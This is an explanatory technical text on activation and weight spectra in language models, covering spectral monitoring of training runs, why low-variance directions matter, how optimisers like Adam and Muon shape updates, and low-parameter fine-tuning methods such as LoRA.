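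The spectral monitor detected all nine damaged runs within 60 steps. It went off before the loss alarm in one run, by 10 steps, at the same time in two, and later in six. It also gave false alarms on all three healthy runs, while the loss alarm gave none.

The false alarms arose because healthy runs with different seeds differed more from each other than each run varied over time. Two seeds are too few to estimate how much seeds differ. To keep the overall false-alarm rate below 5%, each of the ten totals would need a rate of at most 0.5%, which no one can verify from two healthy runs.

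The monitor did give some information about the cause. In all three runs with repeated examples, centred RankMe triggered only the alarm for a rise. In five of the other six damaged runs, it triggered the alarm for a fall within 30 steps.

An alarm can't show whether the benefit of a change outweighs the harm. In the branches that switched to mathematics, the loss on mathematics problems fell from 1.40 to 1.10, while the loss on the original kind of data rose from 2.58 to 2.98. A developer might accept that trade-off, and can see it directly by measuring the loss on both kinds of text.

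All of Wang's results come from one small model, and other evidence on early warning is mixed. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tracked a power-law exponent while training models to classify crashes. For BERT, the exponent crossed its threshold two passes through the data before the validation loss visibly worsened. For ALBERT, a related model, the exponent's stopping signal came about three passes after the loss's.

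### What a spectrum adds to a loss curve

The strongest reason to measure the spectrum is that two models with the same loss can differ internally. Spectral measures also need no labels, but this is not an advantage over a language model's loss, which can be computed on any text by using the next token as the label.

Liu and colleagues trained models with different batch sizes, meaning different amounts of text per update, until they reached the same loss, and found that their spectra differed systematically. Early in training, a steeper decay among the weaker directions also predicted that a run would need more tokens to reach the target loss. The average rank correlation was 0.97 within families of 12-layer models and 0.95 for models with 36 or 48 layers, the largest of which had 3.57 billion parameters. Each family had only a handful of batch sizes, and the prediction worked well only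 at the deepest layer measured. Even so, it could help a developer choose a batch size without completing every run.

Such comparisons require closely matched training settings. Kulkarni, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models*, trained 108 small models and mainly studied the effective rank of a weight matrix, the one that converts the last hidden state into token scores, rather than of the activations. Larger batches and stronger weight decay, a setting that keeps weights small, both raised this rank without reliably improving the model. Loss on familiar text predicted loss on unfamiliar text better than the rank did. The effective rank of the last layer's hidden states varied less between models and did not reliably predict performance either.

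They also tested whether a low rank causes some small models to get worse late in training. Pythia-14M got worse as the rank of this matrix dropped sharply. But a similar model trained with small batches reached a low rank gradually and did not get worse.

Held-out loss therefore gives a better warning of damage, ideally when measured on several kinds of text. The spectrum is more useful afterwards, for helping to diagnose what went wrong. In Wang's tests, a large rise in effective rank pointed to repeated data, while a fall in centred RankMe was more typical of a learning rate that was too high. Both methods depend on the text a developer chooses to measure, so both could miss a change in behaviour that appears only on other prompts.

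## Why directions with little variance can matter

A direction with almost no variance can determine a model's output if a later layer multiplies it by a large weight. Variance measures how much hidden states differ along a direction, not how strongly the rest of the model responds to those differences.

Suppose that a hidden state has two independent coordinates. The first, $x$, has a standard deviation of 10, and the second, $y$, has a standard deviation of 0.1. A later layer computes

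$$z = 0.01x + 5y$$

The coordinate $y$ has 0.01% of the variance, and the participation ratio is 1.0002. But in the output, the term $5y$ has a standard deviation of 0.5 and the term $0.01x$ has a standard deviation of 0.1, so $y$ accounts for 96% of the output variance.

In general, if a layer weights principal direction $i$ by $w_i$, the variance of its output is $\sum_i w_i^2 \lambda_i$. The covariance spectrum gives only the $\lambda_i$. We could make $y$ ten times smaller and its weight ten times larger without changing $z$, so we can't tell from the spectrum alone which directions matter.

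### Removing quiet directions from language models

*Variance Is Not Importance* (Salfati, 2026) also describes importance as variance multiplied by sensitivity. The table shows what happened when Salfati kept only the leading principal directions in the middle layers of GPT-2, a small language model with a width of 768.

| Directions kept | Share of variance | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | about 95% | 3,441 |
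| 64 | about 99% | 524 |
| 256 | about 99.9% | 145 |
| 768 | 100% | 47 |

The weakest 512 directions hold about 0.1% of the variance, but removing them tripled the perplexity.

Quemy (2026), in *Function Lives Where Variance Doesn't*, ran a similar test on the final layers of six models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. All six needed 70% to 90% of their width to keep perplexity within 5% of normal. In GPT-2's final layer, two directions held 90% of the variance, but removing the variation along them barely hurt performance. Li and colleagues saw a similar result when they removed leading directions. Quemy kept the average value along each direction, which matters because models can depend on the nearly constant part of a massive activation.

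Variance is still a useful guide in some layers. In the final layers of the Pythia and Qwen models, the principal directions worked about as well as directions chosen for their effect on the token scores. With 32 directions, Pythia-70M had perplexities of 276 and 285, respectively. In a separate test on a wider model, keeping 32 random directions gave a perplexity of about 29,000.

Directions with little variance seem to matter most for rare tokens. Quemy compressed GPT-2's hidden states, training the compression to preserve the model's predictions. Eight dimensions were enough for 34% of tokens, but 39% needed more than 128, and rare tokens generally needed more dimensions than common ones.

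### Which features get more variance

In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) studied why a network would give an important feature little variance. They trained networks to compute several features that were equally important to the task.

In the simplest experiment, a small network received 32 binary inputs and had two outputs. The easy output was the value of one input, and the hard output was whether the sum of four other inputs was odd. These two features were statistically independent, and the network predicted both perfectly on held-out data. The researchers measured how much of the variance in the last layer before the outputs a linear regression could predict from each feature.

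A follow-up paper, *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025), reports that the easy feature accounted for over 50% of the variance and the hard one for only about 5%. The easy feature's variance kept growing long after the network had learned it, especially while it was learning the hard one.

For a yes-or-no feature, the variance explained has a simple form. If a fraction $p$ of inputs have the feature, and the average activations with and without it are a distance $D$ apart, the feature contributes a variance of

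$$p(1-p)D^2$$

Each feature was present in half of the inputs, so a tenfold gap in variance means the distance $D$ was about three times as large for the easy feature.

The order of learning explains part of the gap. When Lampinen and colleagues trained the hard feature first, the gap narrowed but did not close. A network can also compute a hard feature in several ways, which may spread the relevant activity over more directions. When the researchers trained the hard feature first and counted all variance related to the four hard inputs, the gap disappeared.

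Common features also had more variance than rare ones. Lampinen and colleagues compared features present in 50% and 10% of the data, and suggest that the common ones have more variance because they receive more training updates. But some of the difference follows directly from the formula. With the same distance $D$, a feature present in 10% of inputs has 64% less variance than one present in half. For a feature present in one input in 1,000, the variance is 250 times smaller than for one present in half. A rare behaviour could therefore be almost invisible in the spectrum of ordinary text, even if the model represents it strongly whenever it occurs.

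Similarly, in transformers trained on artificial sequences, simpler features generally had more variance near the output, as did features that the model reported earlier in its answer. In some image models, however, shape had more variance than colour, although the models learned colour first. In small networks trained with Adam, a common optimiser, the hard feature had slightly more variance when training also switched off units at random. Equally important features can therefore have different amounts of variance, but we can't use these experiments to predict which features will have little variance in a large language model.

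### What variance-based methods can miss

Principal component analysis keeps the directions with the most variance, so it first loses the features that account for little variance. When Lampinen and colleagues kept only two principal directions in one of their networks, accuracy on the easy feature was still perfect, but accuracy on the hard feature stayed at chance until they kept at least four. A plot of the top two directions showed two clear clusters for the easy feature and almost no trace of the hard one.

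Representational similarity analysis has the same weakness. It measures the distance between a network's representations of each pair of inputs, then checks whether the same pairs are close together in another network. Lampinen and colleagues applied it to networks trained on the easy feature, the hard feature or both. A network that computed both looked very similar to one that computed only the easy feature, and very different from one that computed only the hard feature. Networks trained on the same hard feature did not look particularly similar to each other. An overseer who used this method to compare a model before and after fine-tuning could therefore miss a new computation that changed few of the distances.

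Researchers use sparse autoencoders to find features that people can interpret. These models rebuild each hidden state from a small number of learned features. Training usually minimises the squared error of the rebuilt state plus a penalty for using many features. Leaving out a feature with 5% of the variance adds at most 5% of the total variance to the squared error. The autoencoder may therefore reach a lower loss by ignoring a low-variance feature if the added error is smaller than the penalty for using it. Lampinen and colleagues raise this concern about squared error but did not test it on a sparse autoencoder.

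### Small singular values in trained weights

Weight matrices can also contain important information in the directions with the smallest singular values. A small singular value means that the matrix shrinks its input along a direction, and the input may vary a lot or very little along that direction.

*Small Singular Values Matter* (Staats, Thamm and Rosenow, 2024) compares the weights of BERT, Pythia-410M and Llama-3.1-8B with the Marchenko-Pastur law, which describes the singular values of large random matrices. Developers initialise weights at random, so the singular values follow this law before training, and later departures from it suggest learning. For a matrix with four times as many rows as columns, the law predicts singular values between 0.5 and 1.5 times a typical scale. For a square matrix, the predicted range starts at zero, so no singular value can fall below the range.

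The matrices that compare tokens during attention had many singular values above the noise range. Pythia's feed-forward matrices, which are not square, had some values above the range and some below it. Two of Llama's three types of feed-forward matrix also had values below the range. In the matrices that produce the final output of each attention step, the values were mostly within the range.

To check whether these departures reflected the data, Staats and colleagues compared the input direction for each singular value with the principal directions of the activations entering that matrix, and recorded the greatest cosine similarity. In one BERT matrix with 768 inputs, this similarity exceeded 0.5 at both ends of the spectrum, compared with a maximum of about 0.12 expected by chance. The similarity was much lower inside the noise range. In Pythia, the directions with large singular values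 began to align with the activations within 1,000 training updates, while those with the smallest values aligned only later.

A small singular value could scale down a high-variance direction, so this alignment does not show that small singular values act on low-variance activations. For example, if activations along one direction have a standard deviation of 100, a singular value of 0.01 reduces it to 1. The next layer can still use the information along that direction, but setting the singular value to zero would remove all of it.

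The researchers then removed a tenth of the singular values at a time from every Pythia matrix of a given type. Removing the largest tenth did the most damage. But in the feed-forward matrices, removing the smallest tenth raised perplexity more than removing some of the middle tenths. The later conference version of *Small Singular Values Matter* reports that removing values outside the noise range did far more harm than removing those inside it.

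Removing the smallest tenth of BERT's singular values sharply reduced its accuracy on yes-or-no questions when done after fine-tuning on that task, but had little effect when done before. Staats and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning relies on small singular values. The comparison is not enough to establish this, because only the model fine-tuned after the removal had a chance to recover through further training. The researchers also warn that compressing an aligned model could damage its alignment, but they did not test safety training.

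### Why another study could discard small singular values

In *Enhancing Accuracy in Deep Learning Using Random Matrix Theory*, Berlyand, Sandier and colleagues (2023) found that they could remove many small singular values from networks without reducing accuracy. They trained simple networks to recognise handwritten digits and items of clothing. After every seven passes through the data, they removed a growing share of the singular values below the upper edge of the noise range, then continued training.

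Pruning the small singular values reduced the number of parameters in the largest network for handwritten digits by 43%, from 18.4 million to 10.5 million. The pruned network reached a test accuracy of about 98.5%, compared with 85% for the same network without pruning. Networks of this kind normally reach about 98% on these digits, so the unpruned network had evidently trained poorly, and the size of the gain is misleading. Still, the result shows that the small singular values were not necessary for good accuracy.

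The two findings are compatible because the networks and tests were different. Berlyand and colleagues assume that each weight matrix is the sum of a random part left over from initialisation and a learned part, which is plausible for a network with millions of parameters and only ten possible answers. Their method leaves a matrix unchanged if it fits the noise law poorly. Staats and colleagues studied pretrained language models and found that removing small singular values did the most harm in matrices that departed from this law.

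The studies also differ in whether the network was trained further after singular values were removed. Berlyand and colleagues let the network adjust its remaining weights after each removal, as BERT could when the removal came before fine-tuning. Staats and colleagues measured Pythia's perplexity immediately after the removal. If a network performs well after removal and further training, it can do without those values, but it may still have been using them before. Even with further training, Berlyand and colleagues advise against removing all the small singular values, because the network may then fail to learn the task.

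### Telling quiet signal from noise

Most directions with little variance may be noise, or at least irrelevant to what the model does. Lampinen and colleagues point out that all but two directions in the last layer of their simple network must be irrelevant, because the network has only two outputs.

The number of directions a language model needs depends on how large a rise in perplexity is acceptable. The models that Quemy tested needed only 29% to 50% of their width if perplexity could rise by 50% instead of 5%. Many low-variance directions therefore seem to make small contributions that add up, and a researcher who thinks that a particular one matters would need to test it.

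The first test is replication on new data, as in the split-half checks of principal directions. A direction fitted on one set of documents should still predict the property of interest on another. With thousands of coordinates, it is easy to find a direction that separates a few dozen examples by chance, but that direction will usually fail on new ones.

*From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) gives an example of a direction that influences how a language model responds. The researchers fitted the direction on 50 items and tested it on another 50, then swapped the two sets. The two fitted directions had a cosine similarity of 0.82, whereas random directions in such a large space would have one close to zero.

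Replication shows that a model represents a property consistently, but not that this representation affects its output. The second test is therefore to intervene on the direction and see whether the output changes. In the same study, the researchers removed the fitted direction from all 80 of the model's layers, since later layers might otherwise restore it. As a control, they removed a random direction, which changed the wording of 42 of the 50 responses in one run and 44 in the other but preserved the behaviour. Without this control, an effect of removing the fitted direction might come only from the disruption that removing any direction causes.

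Researchers can also shift hidden states along a direction instead of removing it. Quemy shifted GPT-2's final hidden states by 5% of their median length and measured the change in the predicted probabilities with KL divergence, which is zero if nothing changes. The average divergence was 0.12 for the eight directions with the most variance, 0.56 for eight random directions, and 6.0 for the eight directions to which the predictions were most sensitive.

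Shifting each direction by the same amount measures sensitivity rather than importance, because the shift can push a low-variance direction far beyond its normal range. In the example with two coordinates, adding 1 to $y$ changes $z$ by 500 times as much as adding 1 to $x$, but the normal variation in $y$ affects $z$ only five times as much as the normal variation in $x$. Replacing a direction's value with its average tests importance better, because it removes exactly the variation that occurs on real text.

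Neither removing a direction nor shifting a representation along it can show that a list of important directions is complete. Removing one direction may have no effect if others carry the same information, and a large shift along one can mask the effects of others. As Lampinen and colleagues note, researchers also usually choose which directions to test with methods such as principal component analysis, so they may never test the low-variance ones.

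## How the activation spectrum directs gradient updates

Plain gradient descent changes a weight matrix fastest along the directions in which its incoming activations are largest. It never changes how the matrix acts on a direction that is absent from the training activations. Both rules follow from a short derivation, but common optimisers such as Adam and Muon each break one of them. Long training also changes the activations, so the rules are a better guide to the start of fine-tuning than to its end.

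### The gradient of a linear layer

A linear layer multiplies each incoming activation $h_i$ by its weight matrix $W$ to give an output $z_i = Wh_i$. Let $\delta_i$ be the output error for token $i$, meaning the derivative of the loss with respect to $z_i$. The weight in row $a$ and column $b$ multiplies coordinate $b$ of the activation and adds the result to coordinate $a$ of the output. Its gradient for this token is therefore coordinate $a$ of $\delta_i$ times coordinate $b$ of $h_i$. For the whole matrix and all tokens,

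$$\nabla_W L = \sum_i \delta_i h_i^\top$$

Every row of the gradient is a weighted sum of training activations. Gradient descent with step size $\eta$ subtracts $\eta$ times this matrix from $W$, so the output for any input $u$ changes by

$$-\eta\sum_i \delta_i\,(h_i^\top u)$$

If an input $u$ is perpendicular to every training activation, training does not change the layer's output for $u$. Suppose the layer is trained on a single token whose activation is (2, 1). The output for an input of (1, −2) does not change, while the output for (1, 1) changes three-fifths as much as the output for the training token.

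This protection applies only at one layer. If earlier layers change too, this layer receives a different vector. Exact perpendicularity is also rare, because the activations of thousands of varied tokens usually vary a little in every direction, so it is more useful to ask how quickly the weights change along each direction.

### Learning speed depends on the eigenvalue

Squared error gives an exact answer. Suppose that the correct output for each activation is $W^*h_i$, and that the loss is half the mean squared error. Let $M = W - W^*$ be the layer's mistake. The gradient is then $MS$, where

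$$S = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i h_i h_i^\top$$

If the activations have a mean of zero, $S$ is essentially their covariance matrix. One step turns $M$ into $M(I - \eta S)$, so along a principal direction $a_k$ with eigenvalue $\lambda_k$,

$$M_{\text{new}}\,a_k = (1-\eta\lambda_k)\,M_{\text{old}}\,a_k$$

The table applies this to eigenvalues of 1 and 0.01, with a step size of 0.5 and equal mistakes at the start.

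| Steps | Mistake left, eigenvalue 1 | Mistake left, eigenvalue 0.01 | Gradient, eigenvalue 1 | Gradient, eigenvalue 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 1 | 0.01 |
| 5 | 3.1% | 97.5% | 0.031 | 0.0098 |
| 10 | 0.1% | 95.1% | 0.001 | 0.0095 |
| 100 | almost none | 60.6% | almost none | 0.0061 |

If the step size exceeds $2/\lambda_1$, each step overshoots so far along the leading direction that the error there grows. The leading eigenvalue therefore limits the step size, which in turn limits how fast the error can shrink along every other direction.

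This can delay learning in the directions that matter most to the output. In the earlier example with $z = 0.01x + 5y$, $x$ has variance 100 and $y$ has variance 0.01, but $y$ accounts for 96% of the output variance. With a step size of 0.01, gradient descent learns the weight on $x$ in one step but takes about 6,900 steps to get halfway to the correct weight on $y$.

### Two predictions about fine-tuning

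These formulas lead to two predictions about fine-tuning. Both are derivations, not experimental findings.

Fine-tuning should first change whatever depends on high-variance directions. If the initial error is the same along two directions with eigenvalues 1 and 0.01, the first step changes the weights 100 times as much along the first as along the second. A short run could therefore leave a behaviour that depends on a low-variance direction almost unchanged. The prediction fails if the pretrained layer already has little error to correct along its high-variance directions.

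Narrow training should also affect unrelated inputs if all activations share a large mean. Gradient descent does not centre the activations. Cao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse and Blessing of Mean Bias in FP4-Quantized LLM Training*, split the gradient exactly into a centred part and a mean part:

$$\sum_i \delta_i h_i^\top = \sum_i (\delta_i-\bar\delta)(h_i-\bar h)^\top + N\,\bar\delta\,\bar h^\top$$

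The mean part of the update shifts the output for a new input $u$ in proportion to $\bar h^\top u$. Inputs that share the same mean get much the same shift, whatever their topic. If the mean is half as long as a typical activation, a step on one token changes the output for an unrelated token, on average, a quarter as much as it changes the output for the training token. The mean part is largest when the errors all point the same way, as they might if every training example rewards the same style, and it vanishes if the errors average to zero.

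Language models' activations seem to have a large shared mean. Cao and colleagues trained Qwen3-0.6B on web text and found that the mean generally grew relative to the activations during training. At a late checkpoint, the mean of the activations entering one of the last feed-forward steps had a cosine similarity of about 0.99 with their leading singular direction. Almost every token had a positive component along that direction, so a few massive activations cannot fully explain the result. The output errors had a weaker mean, however. The study supports the premise of the prediction but doesn't test the prediction, because it concerned low-precision arithmetic rather than narrow fine-tuning. Comparisons of models before and after fine-tuning could test whether narrow training leaves such a trace in practice.

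### When slow directions fit noise

Slow learning can be an advantage when the targets contain noise. In *Random Matrix Theory of Early-Stopped Gradient Flow*, Coeurdoux, Ferré and Bouchaud (2026) analyse a linear layer that starts from random weights and learns from a rank-one target matrix plus noise. In their main example, half of the input directions have an eigenvalue of 1 and the other half 0.01, as in the table. They add the learned matrix to its transpose and check whether the signal appears as a spike outside the noise range.

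A spike never appears if the signal is weak, and it lasts if the signal is strong. At intermediate strength, the spike appears and later vanishes. The signal shows up early, along the fast directions, and training then continues to fit noise along the slow ones. Inputs along the slow directions are a tenth as large as along the fast ones, so fitting the same noise takes weights ten times as large. The best time to stop training is while the spike is present.

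Simulations with a power-law spectrum produced the same three outcomes, and both layers of a small nonlinear network also developed a temporary spike. But in a one-layer attention model, only one of the three weight matrices showed this pattern. Another had spikes perpendicular to the signal, so a spike in trained weights does not prove that a model has learned what its developer intended.

With fewer samples than dimensions, the weights kept their random starting values along every direction absent from the data, as the gradient formula predicts. The signal in this model is spread across fast and slow directions. If it lay only in the slow ones, stopping training early would lose it.

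### Gradients measured in language models

In *AGZO*, Lin, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measured how concentrated gradients are while fine-tuning GPT-2 to classify the sentiment of film reviews. They projected each layer's gradient onto the leading singular directions of its incoming activations. With ten of about 750 directions, the projection was almost identical to the full gradient in most layers. They did not centre the activations, so the shared mean may account for part of this similarity.

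They then used the result to fine-tune models without computing gradients. Their method nudges the weights, checks how the loss changes and updates them accordingly. Restricting the nudges to one leading activation direction per layer worked better than choosing them at random, as earlier methods did.

Davis and Drusvyatskiy (2025), in *When do spectral gradient updates help in deep learning?*, seem to find the opposite. In small language models during pretraining, the activations had a low stable rank, but the gradients were spread over many directions. The paper measures this spread with the nuclear rank, which is the square of the sum of the singular values divided by the sum of their squares. For the token embedding matrix, the gradient's nuclear rank rose from roughly 100 to 400 during training.

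Both results can be right because they weight small singular values differently. Suppose a gradient has one singular value of 1 and 1,000 of 0.01. The largest singular value accounts for 91% of the squared Frobenius norm, which is what a projection measures, but the nuclear rank is 110.

The gradient depends on the output errors as well as the activation spectrum. Liu and colleagues computed the gradient of the last attention layer's output projection matrix on each of 512 validation sequences, stacked these gradients, and took the singular values of the result. When they changed their models in various ways, the activation and gradient spectra moved partly independently. For example, restricting attention to a sliding window changed the gradient spectrum more than the final activation spectrum, although the same change lengthened the context from 1,024 to 65,536 tokens, so the window may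 not be the only cause. Gradient concentration also differed between weight matrices in the same layer.

*Lost in Backpropagation* (2026) finds that the output matrix, which converts the last hidden state into token scores, limits which error directions reach the layers below. With a vocabulary of 128,000 and a width of 4,096, it compresses each 128,000-dimensional error into 4,096 dimensions.

The relationship between activations and gradients also changes during training. In the table, the gradient along the fast direction starts out 100 times as large as the gradient along the slow one. By the tenth step it is only about a tenth as large as the slow one, because almost no error remains in the fast direction. Liu and colleagues prove a general version of this reversal for a toy model in which each component of a task has its own learning rate. Late in training, ranking the components by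 gradient gives the exact reverse of ranking them by activation.

Much of the gradient can lie along directions that contribute little to training progress. *Gradient Descent Happens in a Tiny Subspace* (Gur-Ari, Roberts and Dyer, 2018) found that the gradient soon lies mostly along the few directions in which the loss has the highest curvature. For a linear layer with squared error, these are the high-variance directions of its activations. But in tests on small image networks, *Accelerating Neural Network Training Along Sharp and Flat Directions* (2025) reports that steps restricted to the high-curvature directions stopped reducing the training loss, while steps restricted to all the other directions reduced it as well as ordinary training did. This is probably because the network had already learned the high-curvature directions and the remaining gradient along them mostly reflected differences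 between batches.

### What Adam and Muon change

Most developers train language models with Adam or a related optimiser. Wang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Taming Momentum*, write out its update for each weight:

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_{\text{old}} - \eta\,\frac{\hat m}{\sqrt{\hat v}+\epsilon}$$

Here $\hat m$ is a running average of the weight's gradient, $\hat v$ is a running average of the squared gradient, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. On the first step, $\hat m$ equals the gradient and $\hat v$ equals its square, so every weight moves by about $\eta$, regardless of its gradient's size.

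Adam can change a weight matrix's output even for inputs perpendicular to the training activation. When training on the activation (2, 1), plain gradient descent changes each row of the matrix by a multiple of (2, 1), so the output for the perpendicular input (1, −2) stays the same. Adam's first step changes each row by a multiple of (1, 1), which changes that output.

Adam also speeds up learning for coordinates with little variance. In the example with $x$ and $y$, a step size of 0.01 would bring the weight on $y$ most of the way to its target in about 500 steps. This works because $y$ is a single coordinate. If the low-variance direction were a mixture of coordinates, the high-variance direction would dominate the gradient of every weight, and rescaling each weight's update separately would help much less.

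Muon, a newer optimiser, instead rescales directions, replacing the singular values of a running average of the gradient matrix with values close to 1. If this step is computed exactly, every row of the update stays within the span of the training activations, so the layer's output for inputs perpendicular to that span does not change unless something else changes the weights. Muon does not preserve the order in which directions are learned, because it moves the weights as far along weak directions as along strong ones.

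Davis and Drusvyatskiy predict that this kind of update beats plain gradient descent when the gradient's nuclear rank exceeds the stable rank of the incoming activations. With a nuclear rank of 100 and a stable rank of 2, the guaranteed decrease in the loss is about 50 times as large. The comparison covers only the guarantees for a single step and does not include Adam.

The network's activation function affects this comparison. Functions that mostly output positive numbers give activations a large mean and a low stable rank. Gated functions, which multiply two signals, produce activations with a much smaller mean before training. In a simulation with gated features, plain gradient descent performed better. Davis and Drusvyatskiy also cite an experiment on language models with 160 million parameters. In models without gating, switching only the feed-forward output matrix from Adam to Muon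 gave 62% of the improvement from switching all the attention and feed-forward matrices, compared with 27% in models with gating.

Because Muon equalises the size of its updates across directions, it can amplify directions that contain mostly noise when batches are small. Liu and colleagues suggest this is why batch size affected the activation spectrum more under Muon than under Adam in their models.

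### Nonlinear networks and long training

The gradient formula is exact for every weight matrix in a nonlinear network, but the learning speeds do not stay constant, because training changes the activations and the errors. With the usual next-token loss, the errors also shrink as the model becomes confident.

Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, tested how long the activations stay nearly fixed. They pretrained small transformers on an artificial grammar in which each symbol had six interchangeable expansions, then fine-tuned them on sequences that used only three. The models soon stopped producing the other three, but their hidden states continued to represent all six as equivalent for orders of magnitude more steps.

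A linear approximation of the pretrained model matched the full model's timing for the lowest level of the grammar. It was less accurate afterwards, when the correct output depended on combinations of features. Treating activations as fixed therefore describes early fine-tuning well, at least for simple changes.

The slow change in the hidden states came from accumulated noise. Each Adam step moves a weight by roughly $\eta$. If the steps keep the same sign, the weight moves $\eta t$ in $t$ steps, but if the signs are random, it typically moves only $\eta\sqrt t$. Cutting the learning rate to a third should therefore make the change in behaviour take three times as long and the change in hidden states nine times as long. Results at three learning rates fitted this pattern. The hidden states drifted just as fast without the pressure to further suppress deleted expansions.

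The same separation appeared in a model pretrained on English and French and then fine-tuned only on English. The model stopped writing French long before step 100, but the difference between coherent and scrambled French began to fade from its hidden states only after step 100. Until then, a little training on French immediately restored its ability to write the language. In two open coding models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, the separation appeared only in some cases.

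In the grammar experiments, adding a pull towards the pretrained weights delayed or prevented the drift in hidden states without slowing the change in behaviour.

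## Fine-tuning with very few trained parameters

Training as few as 13 numbers can give a 7-billion-parameter language model most of the benefit of full fine-tuning on some mathematics tests. The model probably had most of the necessary ability already, and the result depends heavily on the model, the task and the training method. Training few parameters does not limit how much the model's behaviour or activations can change.

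### Training in a random subspace

The idea goes back to 2018, when Chunyuan Li and colleagues trained networks inside randomly chosen subspaces of their parameters. *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Aghajanyan, Gupta and Zettlemoyer, 2021) applied the method to pretrained language models. Both studies used models that are very small by current standards, but later work still uses their measure.

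The experiment has four steps:

1. Write all $D$ weights of the pretrained model as one long vector $\theta_0$.
2. Choose a small number $d$, draw a random matrix $P$ with $D$ rows and $d$ columns, and freeze it.
3. Train only a vector $z$ of $d$ numbers, starting from zero, and set the model's weights to

$$\theta = \theta_0 + Pz$$

4. Repeat with other values of $d$ to find the smallest one that reaches 90% of the score of full fine-tuning.

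This smallest $d$ is the intrinsic dimension of the task for that model. For example, if full fine-tuning gives 85% accuracy, the threshold is 76.5%. All the weights can change, but only along $d$ independent directions. In a model with three weights and $P = (2, -1, 3)$, a single trained number $z$ changes the weights by $2z$, $-z$ and $3z$.

Aghajanyan and colleagues measured the intrinsic dimension of two tasks in which a model judges whether two pieces of text mean the same thing. MRPC has about 3,700 training examples, which are pairs of sentences, and QQP has about 363,000, which are pairs of questions.

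| Model | MRPC | QQP |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-Base | 1,608 | 8,030 |
| BERT-Large | 1,037 | 1,200 |
| RoBERTa-Base | 896 | 896 |
| RoBERTa-Large | 207 | 774 |

207 dimensions is very few compared with RoBERTa-Large's roughly 330 million parameters, but requiring only 90% of full fine-tuning's accuracy is lenient for a yes-or-no question. If full fine-tuning reached 90% accuracy, the threshold would be 81%, and tossing a coin would already give 50%. On the other hand, a random subspace is unlikely to be the best one of its size, so a well-chosen subspace might need fewer dimensions.

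Aghajanyan and colleagues also pretrained RoBERTa-Base from scratch and found that the intrinsic dimension of six tasks fell steadily during pretraining. Across many existing models, larger ones generally had a lower intrinsic dimension on MRPC. Pretraining seems to leave a model able to learn many tasks with a small, simple adjustment.

### Why a random subspace can work

In three-dimensional space, a random line through the origin will almost certainly miss any particular point but hit any particular plane that does not pass through the origin. The plane is easy to hit because it constrains only one direction and leaves two free.

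The same reasoning applies to weights. Suppose the loss is low exactly when the $D$ weights satisfy $k$ linear equations. Substituting $\theta_0 + Pz$ for the weights gives $k$ equations in the $d$ entries of $z$. With a random $P$, a solution exists if $d$ is at least $k$ and almost never exists if $d$ is smaller, regardless of $D$.

Real losses are less clear-cut, because some directions matter much more than others. Cheng, Eslamian and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting When Random Low-Dimensional Reparameterizations Train Neural Networks*, derive a formula for a loss that rises quadratically around a solution. Let $c_i$ be the curvature of the loss along direction $i$, and let $s_i$ be the distance from the starting weights to the solution along that direction. Before training, the excess loss is $\frac{1}{2}\sum_i c_i s_i^2$. For a subspace of dimension $d$, one first finds the number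 $\kappa$ that satisfies

$$d = \sum_i \frac{c_i}{c_i+\kappa}$$

and the best excess loss within the subspace is then approximately

$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_i \frac{\kappa}{c_i+\kappa}\,c_i s_i^2$$

A larger subspace gives a smaller $\kappa$. Training removes nearly all of the excess loss along directions with curvature far above $\kappa$, and almost none along directions with curvature far below it.

Both the curvatures and the direction of the needed change therefore affect the threshold. Suppose that 10 directions have a curvature of 100, another 1,000 have a curvature of 0.1, and we can accept an excess loss of 0.5. If the solution is one unit away along a weak direction, the loss starts at 0.05, so no training is necessary. If it is one unit away along a strong direction, the loss starts at 50, and the formula gives $\kappa \approx 1.01$ and $d \approx 100$. Training needs more than 10 dimensions,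 even though 10 are enough to satisfy the 10 strong constraints, because a random subspace mixes all the directions. Satisfying those constraints with so few dimensions would push the weights far along the weak directions and raise the loss again.

Cheng and colleagues tested the formula on artificial losses. With 128 equally strong directions, the threshold was about 114 whether there were 1,024, 4,096 or 16,384 parameters in total. It was slightly below 128 because the test allowed some remaining loss. Changing only the direction of the solution changed the threshold by a factor of up to 37, and the formula's median error was 0.45%. The formula was also accurate to within 1% on curvatures taken from three small image networks, while a version that ignored the solution's direction underestimated the threshold by a factor of up to 21.

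These tests used quadratic approximations, and actual training can behave differently. For a network with 6,634 parameters, the threshold was about 1,480 dimensions under the quadratic approximation, but half of the real training runs succeeded with 939. The two tests defined success differently, so these numbers need not agree. The formula also requires an estimate of where the solution is, which usually means training a model first.

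The effective dimension of activations is not a measure of a task's intrinsic dimension. In a linear layer with squared error, the curvature depends on the variance of the incoming activations, so there are fewer strong constraints on the weights when that variance is concentrated in a few directions. But each output has its own weights, so the number of constraints also depends on the task. If activations had 50 strong directions, a task that fixed all 4,096 outputs would impose 204,800 strong constraints, while one that depended on only a few combinations of outputs would impose far fewer.

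### LoRA, LoRA-XS and TinyLoRA

LoRA freezes each pretrained weight matrix $W$ and adds the product of two thin matrices:

$$W' = W + AB$$

If $W$ is an $m \times n$ matrix, then $A$ is $m \times r$ and $B$ is $r \times n$. The update $AB$ has rank at most $r$ and $r(m+n)$ trained parameters. One of the two matrices starts at zero, so training begins with the original model. After training, developers can add $AB$ to $W$ permanently, so the fine-tuned model takes no more compute to run than the original. *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (Li, Zhang and Giannakis, 2026) gives the example of GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters but needed only 37.7 million LoRA parameters to match full fine-tuning on two tasks.

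Even at rank one, the number of LoRA parameters grows with the width of the model. LoRA-XS avoids this by using the singular vectors of the pretrained matrix:

$$W' = W + U\Sigma R V^\top$$

Here $V$ holds the $r$ leading input directions of $W$, $U$ holds the corresponding output directions, and $\Sigma$ holds the singular values. Training changes only the $r^2$ entries of $R$, so it can recombine the strongest directions of $W$ but cannot introduce new ones.

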